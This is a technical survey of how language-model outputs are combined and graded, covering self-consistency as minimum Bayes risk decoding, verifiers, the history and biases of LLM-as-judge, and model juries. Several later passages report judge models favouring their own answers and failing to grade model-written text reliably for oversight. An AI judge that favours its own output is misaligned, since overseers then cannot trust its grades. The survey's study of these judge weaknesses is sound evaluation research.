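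Their other evidence suggests that many did the latter. In 2018 Hayato Kobayashi combined the outputs of several text generators by picking the one most similar to the rest, and described this as kernel density estimation, a method from statistics. In 2020 Borgeaud and Emerson took the name "range voting" from the theory of elections. Bertsch and colleagues show that both are forms of MBR decoding. The term "self-consistency" has widened from one kind of MBR decoding to a general label for using such methods with large language models.

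They suggest that this drift in terminology may be one reason papers in the field cite so little older work. They also cite studies of scientific language, which find that computer science tends to make its terms out of everyday words and that catchy metaphors become more common as a field gets more public attention. "Self-consistency" fits that pattern and is easier to remember than "minimum Bayes risk decoding with an exact-match loss".

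### Lessons found a second time

If researchers forget an older method, they may also forget what others learned about using it. Bertsch and colleagues argue that people who extended self-consistency rediscovered several properties of MBR decoding, though some of their examples are more convincing than others.

Two good summaries of an article will use different words, so voting by exact match doesn't work for them. In 2023 Jain and colleagues extended self-consistency to open-ended text by scoring each output by how many short runs of words it shared with the others. Kumar and Byrne had used a similar measure to choose translations in 2004. Anyone who knew that self-consistency was minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding could have made the extension by replacing the function that compares answers.

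The evidence that a lesson about filtering was lost is weaker. In 2022 Fu and colleagues improved self-consistency by removing some of the samples before the vote. The most similar MBR technique that Bertsch's team describes is also from 2022. It narrows the candidates with a measure that needs little compute, then selects among them with one that needs more. Cobbe's vote among top-ranked solutions, from 2021, was comparable. This looks more like several groups having the same idea at about the same time than like one group forgetting what another had known for decades.

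Translation researchers had also learned that choosing outputs by an automatic measure of similarity carries over the measure's flaws, which becomes important once voting moves beyond exact answers. MBR decoding with BLEU, a common measure, favors short sentences. COMET, another common measure, is not sensitive enough to names and numbers, and choosing by it produces more mistakes in them. In 2023 Freitag and colleagues found that people did not prefer the settings with the best automatic score.

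Working under a different name wasted some effort, but it also helped Kobayashi. Because he had framed his method as density estimation, he could use results from that field to bound the error from using a finite number of samples.

### Voting against verifiers

A verifier can pick a correct answer that only one sample reached, which a vote can't do. But it needs training data or a capable model, and it makes mistakes. Cobbe's small verifier improved as the number of candidate solutions rose to 400 and then got worse, probably because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that it mistakenly rates highly.

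Li and colleagues combined the two by weighting each vote:

*a*_best = argmax over *a* of Σᵢ 1[*aᵢ* = *a*] · *fᵢ*

Here *fᵢ* is the verifier's estimate of the probability that sample *i* is correct. Setting every *fᵢ* to 1 gives self-consistency. Setting it to 1 for the top few samples and 0 for the rest gives Cobbe's vote. Li's team compared a plain vote, a verifier alone and the weighted vote on GSM8K, using 100 samples from each of three OpenAI models:

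| Model answering the questions | Plain vote | Verifier alone | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 21.3% | 27.0% | 30.6% |
| text-davinci-002 | 61.3% | 62.7% | 68.9% |
| code-davinci-002 | 80.0% | 65.9% | 82.3% |

The verifier helped the weakest model most. The verifier was itself a small model trained with only 1,000 questions, and on its own it did far worse than the plain vote when code-davinci-002 was answering. Its benefit also depended on the task. On puzzles about family relationships, code-davinci-002 scored 43.8% with a plain vote and 95.9% with the verifier.

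Uesato and colleagues found a larger advantage on GSM8K after training a 70-billion-parameter model on worked solutions. With 96 samples, a plain vote gave the wrong answer to 22.3% of problems. Weighting the votes with a reward model, or verifier, cut this to 14.8%. They also asked people to check the reasoning behind correct answers. About 11% of the solutions chosen by plain voting contained a mistake, against 4% of those chosen with the reward model. The raters often disagreed, so these figures are rough, but it makes sense that a method that ignores reasoning would let more bad reasoning through.

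Drawing more samples doesn't close the gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from a small Llama model on 128 competition maths problems. With 100 samples, at least one was correct for 82.9% of the problems, and with 10,000 this rose to 98.4%. But the best result from voting or a reward model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Many of the correct answers were too rare to win a vote, and the reward model failed to identify them.

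A reliable automatic check changes this. When Brown's team used software tests to judge the output of a DeepSeek coding model, the share of programming problems it solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. About 11% of the problems had tests that gave different results for the same code, but one correct attempt was usually enough to solve a problem.

Voting remained the usual baseline in 2025 and 2026. In *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk*, Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues at IBM (2025) return to its older name, describing majority voting as MBR decoding with exact match, and credit Bertsch's team for the equivalence. They treat Li's weighted vote as a version of the same method, and say the "consensus" scores of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also fit the definition. They concede that, for the same amount of computing, combining finished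 answers typically improves accuracy less than training a model to reason at length.

Agrawal and colleagues made the most recent comparison, in November 2026. They took four samples from models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and accepted the answer if all four agreed. If not, they showed the competing solutions to gpt-oss-120b, a much larger OpenAI model, without saying how many votes each had received. When gpt-oss-120b could reason freely before choosing, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 94.1% on GSM8K, from 56.4% to 66.0% on a harder set called MATH-500, and from 24.0% to 36.7% on JEEBench. The same model had helped select half of the problems, but the gains held on the other half.

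These figures show that a strong model can improve on the votes of weak ones, but not that this is the best use of a strong model, because Agrawal's team did not have gpt-oss-120b answer the questions itself. They also didn't try using the checker's compute to collect more votes, although they estimate that this would have added little. When larger models answered, always picking the best of four samples would have scored only about 2 points higher than the vote on GSM8K, so a checker could have helped only a little.

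When the small models checked their own samples with a structured checklist, accuracy was 2 to 3 points lower than with the plain vote on all three benchmarks. Their checks were too unreliable to justify overturning the majority. On GSM8K, an answer with three of four votes had odds of about 3.5 to 1 of being right, while an answer with the one remaining vote had odds of about 0.11 to 1. To justify choosing the minority answer, a checker would have to approve correct solutions about 32 times as often as wrong ones. With the same checklist, gpt-oss-120b approved correct solutions 47.5 times as often as wrong ones, but the small models did so only 1.6 times as often. In one problem, a girl earns $4 for each time she mows the lawn after the first four. A small model quoted this condition correctly, then approved a solution that paid her for every time.

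## Using a language model to grade answers

LLM-as-judge can handle texts that exact-match voting can't, such as a travel blog or a translation, because a model reads them instead of counting matches. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, June 2023) gave the method its usual name. Other groups had been building model graders under other names since 2020, and at least five versions came out in February and March 2023.

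### What the judge reads

Zheng's team, most of them at Berkeley, distinguish three forms of grading. In pairwise comparison, the judge gets a question and two answers, and picks the better answer or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer, from 1 to 10 in their version. Reference-guided grading adds a worked solution to the prompt, and can be combined with either of the other two.

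They begin their pairwise prompt by telling the model to act as an impartial judge. They then list what to consider (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail) and ask for a short explanation before the verdict. They also tell the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers and the assistants' names. The verdict must be a single letter in a fixed format, so a program can read it. The question and the two answers follow, with labels marking where each answer begins and ends. For maths, they ask only about correctness and helpfulness, and tell the judge to compare both answers with the reference and correct any mistakes.

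Comparing every pair of *n* models takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 verdicts per question, which is 15 for six models and 190 for twenty, while single-answer grading takes only *n*. But a judge that scores answers one at a time may give the same score to two answers of slightly different quality. Replacing the judge with a newer model is also likely to change its scores more than its pairwise verdicts.

### Swapping the order

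A judge should prefer the same answer whichever one it reads first. To check this, a tester runs the comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. If the same answer wins both times, the judge prefers that answer. If the answer shown first wins both times, the verdict depends on the order rather than the answers.

In one case, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two answers about business etiquette in Japan. GPT-4 preferred whichever answer came first, citing answer A's coverage of dress code and language in one run and answer B's coverage of forms of address and eye contact in the other. Either explanation would have sounded reasonable to someone who saw only one run.

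To measure the effect, the team put each of 80 questions to GPT-3.5 twice, which gave them 80 pairs of very similar answers. Three judges then compared each pair in both orders:

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

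The team had told all three models in the prompt to ignore the order of the answers. The test was deliberately hard. Even people sometimes couldn't tell the answers apart, and a judge that is inconsistent here may be consistent when one answer is clearly better. Part of Claude's bias came from the assistants' names. When the team renamed them, Claude's consistency rose to 56.2%, and it favoured the second answer more often than the first.

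The simplest remedy for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice, which doubles the cost. Randomising the order is cheaper and evens out the bias over many questions, but it doesn't correct any single verdict. Adding three examples of good judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%. Zheng and colleagues decided against using the examples, partly because the longer prompts cost four times as much and a consistent judge can still be wrong.

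### Graders before 2023

Translation researchers were the first to use language models as graders. The older BLEU measure counts the short runs of words that a machine translation shares with a human one. In 2020, two groups published BLEURT and COMET, each a small pretrained language model trained further on human ratings to predict the rating a person would give. Both return only a number, and they need new human ratings for each new kind of task.

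*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, September 2021) is a benchmark of 817 questions that tempt people into repeating popular falsehoods, for example about what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. People had to read every answer to grade it, so the team trained GPT-judge, a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, on about 22,000 answers labelled true or false.

TruthfulQA tested whether GPT-judge could grade answers from unfamiliar models by training it on answers from all but one model family and testing it on the remaining family. The paper reports 90–96% agreement with human labels, which matches its results for the largest model in each family. On long-form answers from GPT-3, agreement fell to 80%. GPT-judge marked as false one such answer that first gave the monster as the largest animal in Loch Ness, then said this was a joke and named the Atlantic salmon.

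Lin and colleagues knew about learned metrics and compared GPT-judge with a method that used one, BLEURT. On answers from the largest model in one family, GPT-judge agreed with the human labels 91.1% of the time and the BLEURT method agreed 70.5% of the time. But GPT-judge was built only for their 817 questions.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from December 2022, dropped the specially trained grader. In one step, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers. In a later step, a model chose which of two responses better fitted a written principle. Anthropic then trained its assistant on these choices, which replaced human judgments of harmfulness. This is effectively pairwise comparison, though not called that. Because it was used for training, someone looking for a way to measure the quality of summaries or chatbots could easily have missed it.

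### February and March 2023

Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *GPTScore*, posted their method in February. It doesn't ask the model for an opinion. The prompt describes the task and the quality of interest, for instance by asking for a fluent and grammatical summary of an article. The score is how probable the model finds the summary that is already there:

GPTScore = Σₜ *wₜ* log p(*hₜ* | *h*₁ … *hₜ*₋₁, prompt)

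Here *hₜ* is token number *t* of the text being graded, and *wₜ* is its weight, which the team kept equal for all tokens. They assume that a model assigns good text a higher probability when it follows a description of good text. GPTScore is an acknowledged adaptation of BARTScore (2021), an earlier metric that also used the probability of a text under a language model. Fu and colleagues cite BARTScore and compare their results with it. Their main change was the written instruction, which lets a user change what the score measures without retraining anything.

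In *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, Microsoft researchers Kocmi and Federmann (2023) simply asked a language model to rate translations from 0 to 100, where 0 means "no meaning preserved". They got their first good results with this method, called GEMBA, in early February. They tested it by checking how often it ranked two translation systems in the same order as professional raters. The best existing metric agreed with the raters 85.0% of the time, and GEMBA reached 89.8% after they added GPT-4.

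GEMBA did less well on single sentences, where it came slightly behind the best trained metrics. With the main prompt, more than half of GPT-4's scores were exactly 95, so many translations tied. Averaging over thousands of sentences still separates good systems from bad ones, but it doesn't help someone check whether one particular answer is right.

In early March 2023, *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (Wang, Liang and colleagues) adapted GEMBA's prompts to other kinds of natural language generation (NLG), including summaries and stories. The lead author, Jiaan Wang, is not the Wang of the self-consistency paper. On one set of summaries, ChatGPT's scores had an average correlation of 0.425 with human ratings, compared with 0.385 for the best older metric tested.

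OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 (Willison, 2023). TechBriefly's *You can improve GPT-4 with OpenAI Evals* (2023) reports that the company released Evals, its software for testing models, at the same time. OpenAI's *Getting Started with OpenAI Evals* (2024) explains how to have a model grade answers, for example by asking it to reason about whether a joke is funny and then answer yes or no. This guide came out a year after the software, so it can't show that the first release included model grading. Zheng and colleagues listed Evals in June 2023 among other projects that had tried the approach, which is better evidence that it did.

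Two more versions appeared at the end of the month. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, posted theirs on 29 March. The model first writes its own list of grading steps, then follows them and fills in a form with a score from 1 to 5. Models tend to give the same whole number again and again, so the team took an average weighted by probability:

score = Σᵢ p(*sᵢ*) × *sᵢ*

If the model gives a 60% probability to a score of 3 and 40% to a score of 4, the summary gets 3.4. Liu and colleagues could not see GPT-4's probabilities, so they sampled 20 scores for each text and used their frequencies instead. This applies the previous section's technique to the judge rather than the answer.

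On 30 March, the Berkeley group and its partners announced a chatbot called Vicuna, with GPT-4 as the judge of its quality.

### Claims to have been first

Kocmi and Federmann call their work, to the best of their knowledge, "the pioneering effort" in using large language models for quality assessment. Taken literally, this is wrong, because GPT-judge was already grading answers in 2021. It isn't quite right even for translation, since Fu and colleagues had tested GPTScore on Chinese-to-English translation. Kocmi and Federmann can still claim to have been early in asking a model, in words, to rate a translation. They don't cite GPTScore, but the two projects were under way at the same time and used different procedures, so the omission is poor evidence of either borrowing or neglect.

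They also mention that another group "independently published a related report" after theirs, which is generous to a rival but also protects their own claim to have published first.

Jiaan Wang and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, they were the first to use ChatGPT as a general metric for natural language generation (NLG). The claim is narrow, because GPTScore had already used other language models as a general metric and GEMBA had already used ChatGPT as a more specialized one. Wang and colleagues cite both papers and say that GEMBA inspired their prompts, so their work is an acknowledged adaptation.

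Liu's and Zheng's teams both say that nobody had studied the method systematically, but neither claims to have invented it. Their statement is fair for chatbots, which Zheng's team studied, but less fair for summaries, because GPTScore's tests had already covered 37 datasets.

The citations are patchy. The published version of G-Eval, from December 2023, credits GPTScore and says that people were using GPT-4 to evaluate smaller models such as Alpaca and Vicuna. Liu's team must have added the remark about Vicuna in a revision, since their first version came out the day before Vicuna did. The remark about Alpaca looks mistaken, because the Vicuna announcement says Alpaca's own authors evaluated it.

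Zheng and colleagues do not cite GPTScore, GEMBA, G-Eval or Constitutional AI. They cite *TruthfulQA* for its questions, but not for GPT-judge, the model released with them. They were interested in older work, since they trace position bias to a 1984 marketing study and borrow the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology. They probably missed these precedents because of vocabulary, as translation researchers called such graders "metrics" and Anthropic called the same thing "AI feedback". Credit has since shifted further, with *Metric Match* (2026) saying that Gu and colleagues popularised LLM-as-judge, a reference to a survey of the method that came after Zheng's paper.

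### Whether GPT-4 set it off

The dates rule out GPT-4 as the source of the idea:

| First public | Grader | Model that did the grading |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | BLEURT and COMET | Small models trained on human ratings |
| September 2021 | GPT-judge (Lin and colleagues) | GPT-3, trained on human labels |
| December 2022 | Constitutional AI | Anthropic's own models |
| February 2023 | GPTScore (Fu and colleagues) | 19 models, up to GPT-3 |
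| February 2023 | GEMBA (Kocmi and Federmann) | GPT-3.5, later also GPT-4 |
| Early March 2023 | ChatGPT as evaluator (Jiaan Wang and colleagues) | ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI Evals, released with GPT-4 | The user's choice |
| 29 March 2023 | G-Eval (Liu and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| 30 March 2023 | Vicuna evaluation | GPT-4 |

GPT-3.5 is a more likely cause of the cluster in February and early March. Kocmi and Federmann found a sharp threshold among the OpenAI models they tried. GPT-2 and the smallest GPT-3 model gave no meaningful scores, and the next two sizes did little better than guessing. Text-davinci-002, an early GPT-3.5 model, ranked translation systems correctly 85.8% of the time, slightly better than the best trained metric. Anyone who had tried the same prompt on a weaker model would have concluded that the method didn't work.

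GPT-4 made the method good enough for more tasks. On summaries, G-Eval with GPT-3.5 had a correlation of 0.401 with human ratings, below the 0.474 of UniEval, an older trained metric. With GPT-4, G-Eval reached 0.514. The Vicuna team, which published 16 days after GPT-4's release, wrote that advances in GPT-4 had made them curious about automated evaluation.

Several groups drew on a common source for their instructions, which counts against their independence, although using the same model doesn't. Kocmi and Federmann took their wording from a form for human raters. Jiaan Wang and colleagues describe treating ChatGPT as a human evaluator. G-Eval's prompt includes the instruction to "keep this document open while reviewing", which makes sense only for a person. People had been writing such instructions for decades, and giving them to a model was the obvious next step once one could follow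 them. GEMBA, G-Eval and Vicuna therefore most plausibly arose in parallel from a shared source, although nothing proves that the later teams hadn't seen the earlier papers.

### How Vicuna scored 92%

Students and advisers from several universities made Vicuna-13B by further training Meta's LLaMA model on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), which announced the model, put its quality at more than 90% of ChatGPT's, with a note attributing the figure to a "fun and non-scientific evaluation with GPT-4".

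The team chose eight categories, including roleplay, coding and maths, and had GPT-4 generate ten questions for each. They collected answers to all 80 from five chatbots. For each question, they put Vicuna's answer and a rival's into one prompt, and GPT-4 gave both a score out of 10. Added up over 80 questions, the maximum was 800:

| Rival | Rival's total | Vicuna's total |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 |
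| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 |

The headline figure of 92% is a ratio of scores (638 / 693). Such a ratio is hard to interpret because nobody knows what a score of zero would mean or whether the step from 4 to 5 is as big as the step from 8 to 9. LMSYS also reported a simpler figure from the same data. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer at least as good as ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions and preferred ChatGPT's on the other 55%.

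The table also shows Vicuna's total varying from 638 to 704 depending on its opponent, even though the questions were the same. GPT-4 seems to have marked Vicuna down beside a strong answer and up beside a weak one, so the scores are partly relative, although they look like absolute grades.

LMSYS warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and maths, and that their framework was not yet rigorous. They did not report swapping the order of the answers or checking the verdicts against human raters.

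### What the June paper tested

The same group then tested the judge itself. Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 new questions, each with a follow-up. They collected answers from six models and about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. They also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer.

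GPT-4 agreed with the human experts on 85% of the MT-Bench comparisons, while two experts agreed with each other on 81%. This is the source of the often-repeated claim that strong judges agree with people over 80% of the time. The figures leave out ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. When those are included as ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 63% of the time. GPT-4 still did as well as a person, but about a third of the comparisons had no clear winner.

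Leaving out ties also hides differences between judges. On the Arena questions, GPT-4 agreed with visitors 87% of the time, Claude-v1 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. But GPT-4's figure covers 63% of the comparisons and Claude-v1's only 48%, because Claude-v1 gave a clear and consistent verdict less often. Agreement also varied with the models being compared, from around 70% when two models were about equally good to nearly 100% when one was far better.

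When experts disagreed with GPT-4, the team showed them its explanation. The experts called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 could help people judge better, but a fluent explanation can also persuade someone of a wrong verdict, as the two explanations about Japanese etiquette show.

The weaker judges usually rated an answer higher when it was padded with repetition. The team took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding any information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each rated the padded answer higher in 21 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two.

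Maths was GPT-4's worst subject as a judge. In one problem, a man buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which comes to $280. One chatbot answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 correctly calculated the three subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but added them to get $295 and judged the second chatbot correct. When the team asked GPT-4 the same question without showing it any answers, it got $280.

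They repeated this kind of test with ten maths questions, each in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. Telling it to solve the problem itself before judging cut this to 6, but it often copied the mistake from the answer it was judging. The best method was to have GPT-4 solve the problem in a separate run, without seeing the chatbots' answers, and then include its solution in the judging prompt as a reference. This cut the failures to 3. The sample is small, but the drop from 14 to 3 is too large to be luck. The method required no outside knowledge, because GPT-4 was able to find the right answer itself when it hadn't read a wrong one first.

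Judges may also reward style over substance. Training LLaMA-7B on 3,000 good conversations raised its MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Vicuna-13B scored 6.39 on MT-Bench, which is 80% of the 7.94 scored by GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The figure in the announcement was 92%, although the questions and the form of grading had both changed.

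### When a judge can replace people

Later studies found that a model judge can match people on one kind of text and fail on another. On JUDGE-BENCH, a 2025 benchmark, reliability varied with which quality was being judged and with the expertise of the human raters, according to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026). A mediocre model may also look as good as the human raters if they disagree among themselves.

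*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, uses a stricter test than how often the judge agrees with people. It tests whether the judge could replace a human reviewer picked at random. The judge passes if ω, the share of reviewers it could replace, is at least 0.5. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored 0.60 on solutions written by people. This means each could replace three of the five reviewers, but five reviewers are too few for a statistically conclusive result.

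A second comparison, with a single expert's grades, is more worrying. GPT-5.4-mini again scored 0.60 on solutions written by people, but 0.00 on solutions written by language models. A team that had validated this judge on students' work would not have known that it fails on text written by language models, which is the kind of text that oversight needs it to judge.

Liu and colleagues had similarly found in 2023 that G-Eval gave higher average scores to summaries by GPT-3.5 than to summaries by professional writers, even when human judges had preferred the writers' summaries. They suggested that good summaries are hard to rank, since the human judges hardly agreed with one another, and that a model may apply the same criteria when it writes and when it grades. Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human judges gave it, and that Claude-v1 gave itself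 one 25% higher, but they had too little data to determine whether this was self-preference.

Later work supports the suspicion. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that judges recognise and favour their own writing, and that the cause may be how familiar a text seems to the judge, regardless of who wrote it. If so, choosing a judge from a different company won't fully remove the bias. OpenAI recommends grading with a different model and comparing its grades with people's before relying on it at scale.

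The position and length of answers also remain sources of bias, but both can be addressed. Scoring each answer in its own prompt removes the order. *Metric Match* notes that AlpacaEval, a benchmark judged by a model, adjusts its results statistically for length. Repeating a verdict does not correct bias, however. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a panel of people.

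Errors that several judges share are harder to deal with. A 2025 study of more than 350 models, cited in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors, even when they come from different companies. *UDHRBench* (2026) reports that JudgeBench, a test of judges on difficult answers, found little agreement among judges. Both findings can be true, because two judges may disagree on many hard questions and still, when both are wrong, be wrong in the same way more often than chance would produce.

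Judges can also change without their users knowing. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares human markers with models that mark essays. The models differed widely in harshness, as untrained people do, but were no worse than trained markers at keeping a good overall impression of an essay from raising every separate mark. However, companies updated the models without announcing it, so a judge could disappear in the middle of a study. Researchers can't detect any of this from the usual agreement figures, but they can by having the judge mark a fixed set of essays at regular intervals and tracking its harshness, which costs a few hundred dollars.

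## Panels of models that vote

A model jury can cancel out the biases of any single judge, but only if its members make different mistakes. In April 2024 researchers at the AI company Cohere found that three small models together agreed with people better than GPT-4 did, at less than a seventh of the cost. In November 2025 a YouTuber and Andrej Karpathy each presented a model council that drew wide attention, but neither measured whether the council was right more often than its members. By 2026 other researchers had found that juries much larger than Cohere's were worth only about two independent votes.

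### Combining the verdicts

When each judge either accepts or rejects an answer, a jury can go by majority or require unanimity. Suppose that each of three judges accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and that their mistakes have nothing to do with each other:

| Rule | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90% | 20% |
| Majority of three | 97.2% | 10.4% |
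| All three must accept | 72.9% | 0.8% |

A majority vote accepts fewer wrong answers than a single judge and sends back fewer correct ones. Requiring unanimous approval stops almost every wrong answer but also sends back more than a quarter of the correct ones, so it makes sense when accepting a wrong answer would do much more harm than an unnecessary review.

When judges give scores, a jury can average them. An average keeps more information than a vote, but one outlying score can change it a lot. Scores of 5, 4 and 1 average 3.3, even though two of the three judges rated the answer highly.

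### The jury theorem

The mathematical case for juries goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose an odd number *n* of voters choose between two options, and each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the majority is right is

P(*n*) = Σₖ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), for *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. As with repeated samples from one model, extra voters help if *p* is above one half and hurt if it is below. Above one half, the majority approaches certainty as the jury grows. With *p* = 0.7, a majority of nine is right 90.1% of the time.

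Independence here means that, for a given right answer, one judge's mistake doesn't change the probability that another judge makes one. If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and always err together, their majority vote is also right 70% of the time. Most classical methods of combining votes assume independence, as Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) point out in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*. They prove that the error rate of such a method can stay above a fixed level as judges are added, even when every judge does better than chance, because the method treats a cluster of judges with the same wrong answer as strong evidence. A method that accounts for how the judges' errors depend on each other can avoid this, and its error rate falls towards zero as the panel grows.

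### How many votes a jury is worth

Survey statisticians have a formula for the information lost when responses are correlated, which Leslie Kish set out in 1965. To apply it to a jury, let *Xᵢ* be 1 if judge *i* is wrong about an item and 0 if it is right. Suppose that each *Xᵢ* has variance σ² and that each pair of judges has correlation *r*. The variance of the average error is then

Var(*X̄*) = (1/*n*²) [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ²] = (σ²/*n*) [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

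The term *n*σ² comes from the judges' own variances, and the other term comes from the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. For *m* independent judges, the variance would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Nine judges with a correlation of *r* = 0.44 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99 independent votes. They would be equivalent to nine votes if *r* were 0 and one if *r* were 1. Adding more judges with the same correlation raises the total toward a limit of 1/*r*, or about 2.3 votes.

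The formula assumes that every pair of judges is equally correlated, so for real judges *r* is an average across pairs. It also compares how much the judges' average error varies, not how often the majority is right. A panel worth two votes may be more or less accurate than any two particular judges.

### Cohere's jury of small models

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, built a panel from three companies' models: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They compared it with GPT-4, then the usual choice for a single judge, in three settings:

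- **Single-hop questions.** A chatbot looks up evidence and answers a question. Each judge compares the answer with a reference answer and marks it correct or incorrect, and the majority decides. The questions came from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA.
- **Multi-hop questions.** The chatbot has to search several times to answer. The judging works in the same way, on questions from Bamboogle and, again, HotpotQA.
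- **Chatbot Arena Hard.** The judges compare a chatbot's answers to 500 difficult user prompts with answers from a version of GPT-4. The team averaged the scores, which ran from 1 to 5, because three judges often produced no clear majority.

Counting HotpotQA twice, this makes six datasets. For the single-hop questions, the team measured agreement with Cohere's human annotators by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

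κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the observed rate of agreement and *pₑ* is the rate expected by chance. If a judge agrees with people 90% of the time and chance would give 70%, its kappa is 0.67.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
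| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets but did only about as well as its own best member. It led Haiku by 0.014 on Natural Questions and Command R by 0.004 on TriviaQA, and trailed Haiku by 0.006 on HotpotQA. But the best member varied by dataset, which is a good reason to use a panel if nobody knows in advance which judge to trust.

GPT-4 did poorly partly because of its prompt. Verga's team suspected that it was using outside knowledge when it only had to compare an answer with a reference. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions to 0.725, closing almost three-quarters of the gap to the panel.

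On Chatbot Arena Hard, the panel's ranking of chatbots had a correlation of 0.917 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.817 for GPT-4 and 0.883 for both Haiku and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 ranked another version of itself second, while human voters ranked it fourth. The panel reduced this kind of favouritism. On HotpotQA's multi-hop questions, the gap between the panel's scores and the human scores varied less across chatbots than any single judge's did (a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5).

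Running all three models in the panel cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 and $30. The panel was seven to eight times cheaper, depending on the mix of input and output tokens. The saving came from using small models, and any one of them alone would have been cheaper still. Verga and colleagues left maths, reasoning and how to choose a panel's members for later work.

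### Earlier juries and who cites them

Verga's team acknowledge that their panel adapts earlier ideas. They cite a 2023 paper on peer ranking by Ruosen Li, Teerth Patel and Xinya Du, which used several judges to reduce bias, and note that it covered only large models and pairwise comparisons. They also point out that researchers had long pooled human annotators' judgments for the same reason.

In June 2024, two months after Verga's paper, *Language Model Council*, by Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, described a council of models that write a test together, take it and rank each other's answers. The researchers tried it with 20 models on emotional intelligence, using questions about conflicts between people. They contrast their council with earlier work that used "a panel of smaller models" to reduce cost or bias, which closely describes Verga's jury. They gave the project a website, llm-council.com.

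Later papers on juries don't all cite the same earlier work. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites Verga's team but neither the peer-ranking paper nor *Language Model Council*. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) cites *Language Model Council* and ChatEval, a system whose judges debate in assigned roles, but not Verga's team. It also traces the idea of a jury to a 1985 paper on N-version programming, in which engineers run several independently written programs side by side so that a fault in one doesn't bring down the system.

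### PewDiePie's council

Felix Kjellberg, who has about 110 million subscribers on YouTube as PewDiePie, built a council at home on a computer with ten graphics cards. His video about it was out by 2 November 2025, the date of The Express Tribune's *PewDiePie unveils custom AI chat system powered by a ‘council’ of bots* (2025). The procedure had four steps:

1. Run the same Qwen model on eight graphics cards, and give each copy a different personality.
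2. Put the question to all eight copies.
3. Have all eight vote on the answers.
4. Delete the members whose answers get too few votes, and replace them.

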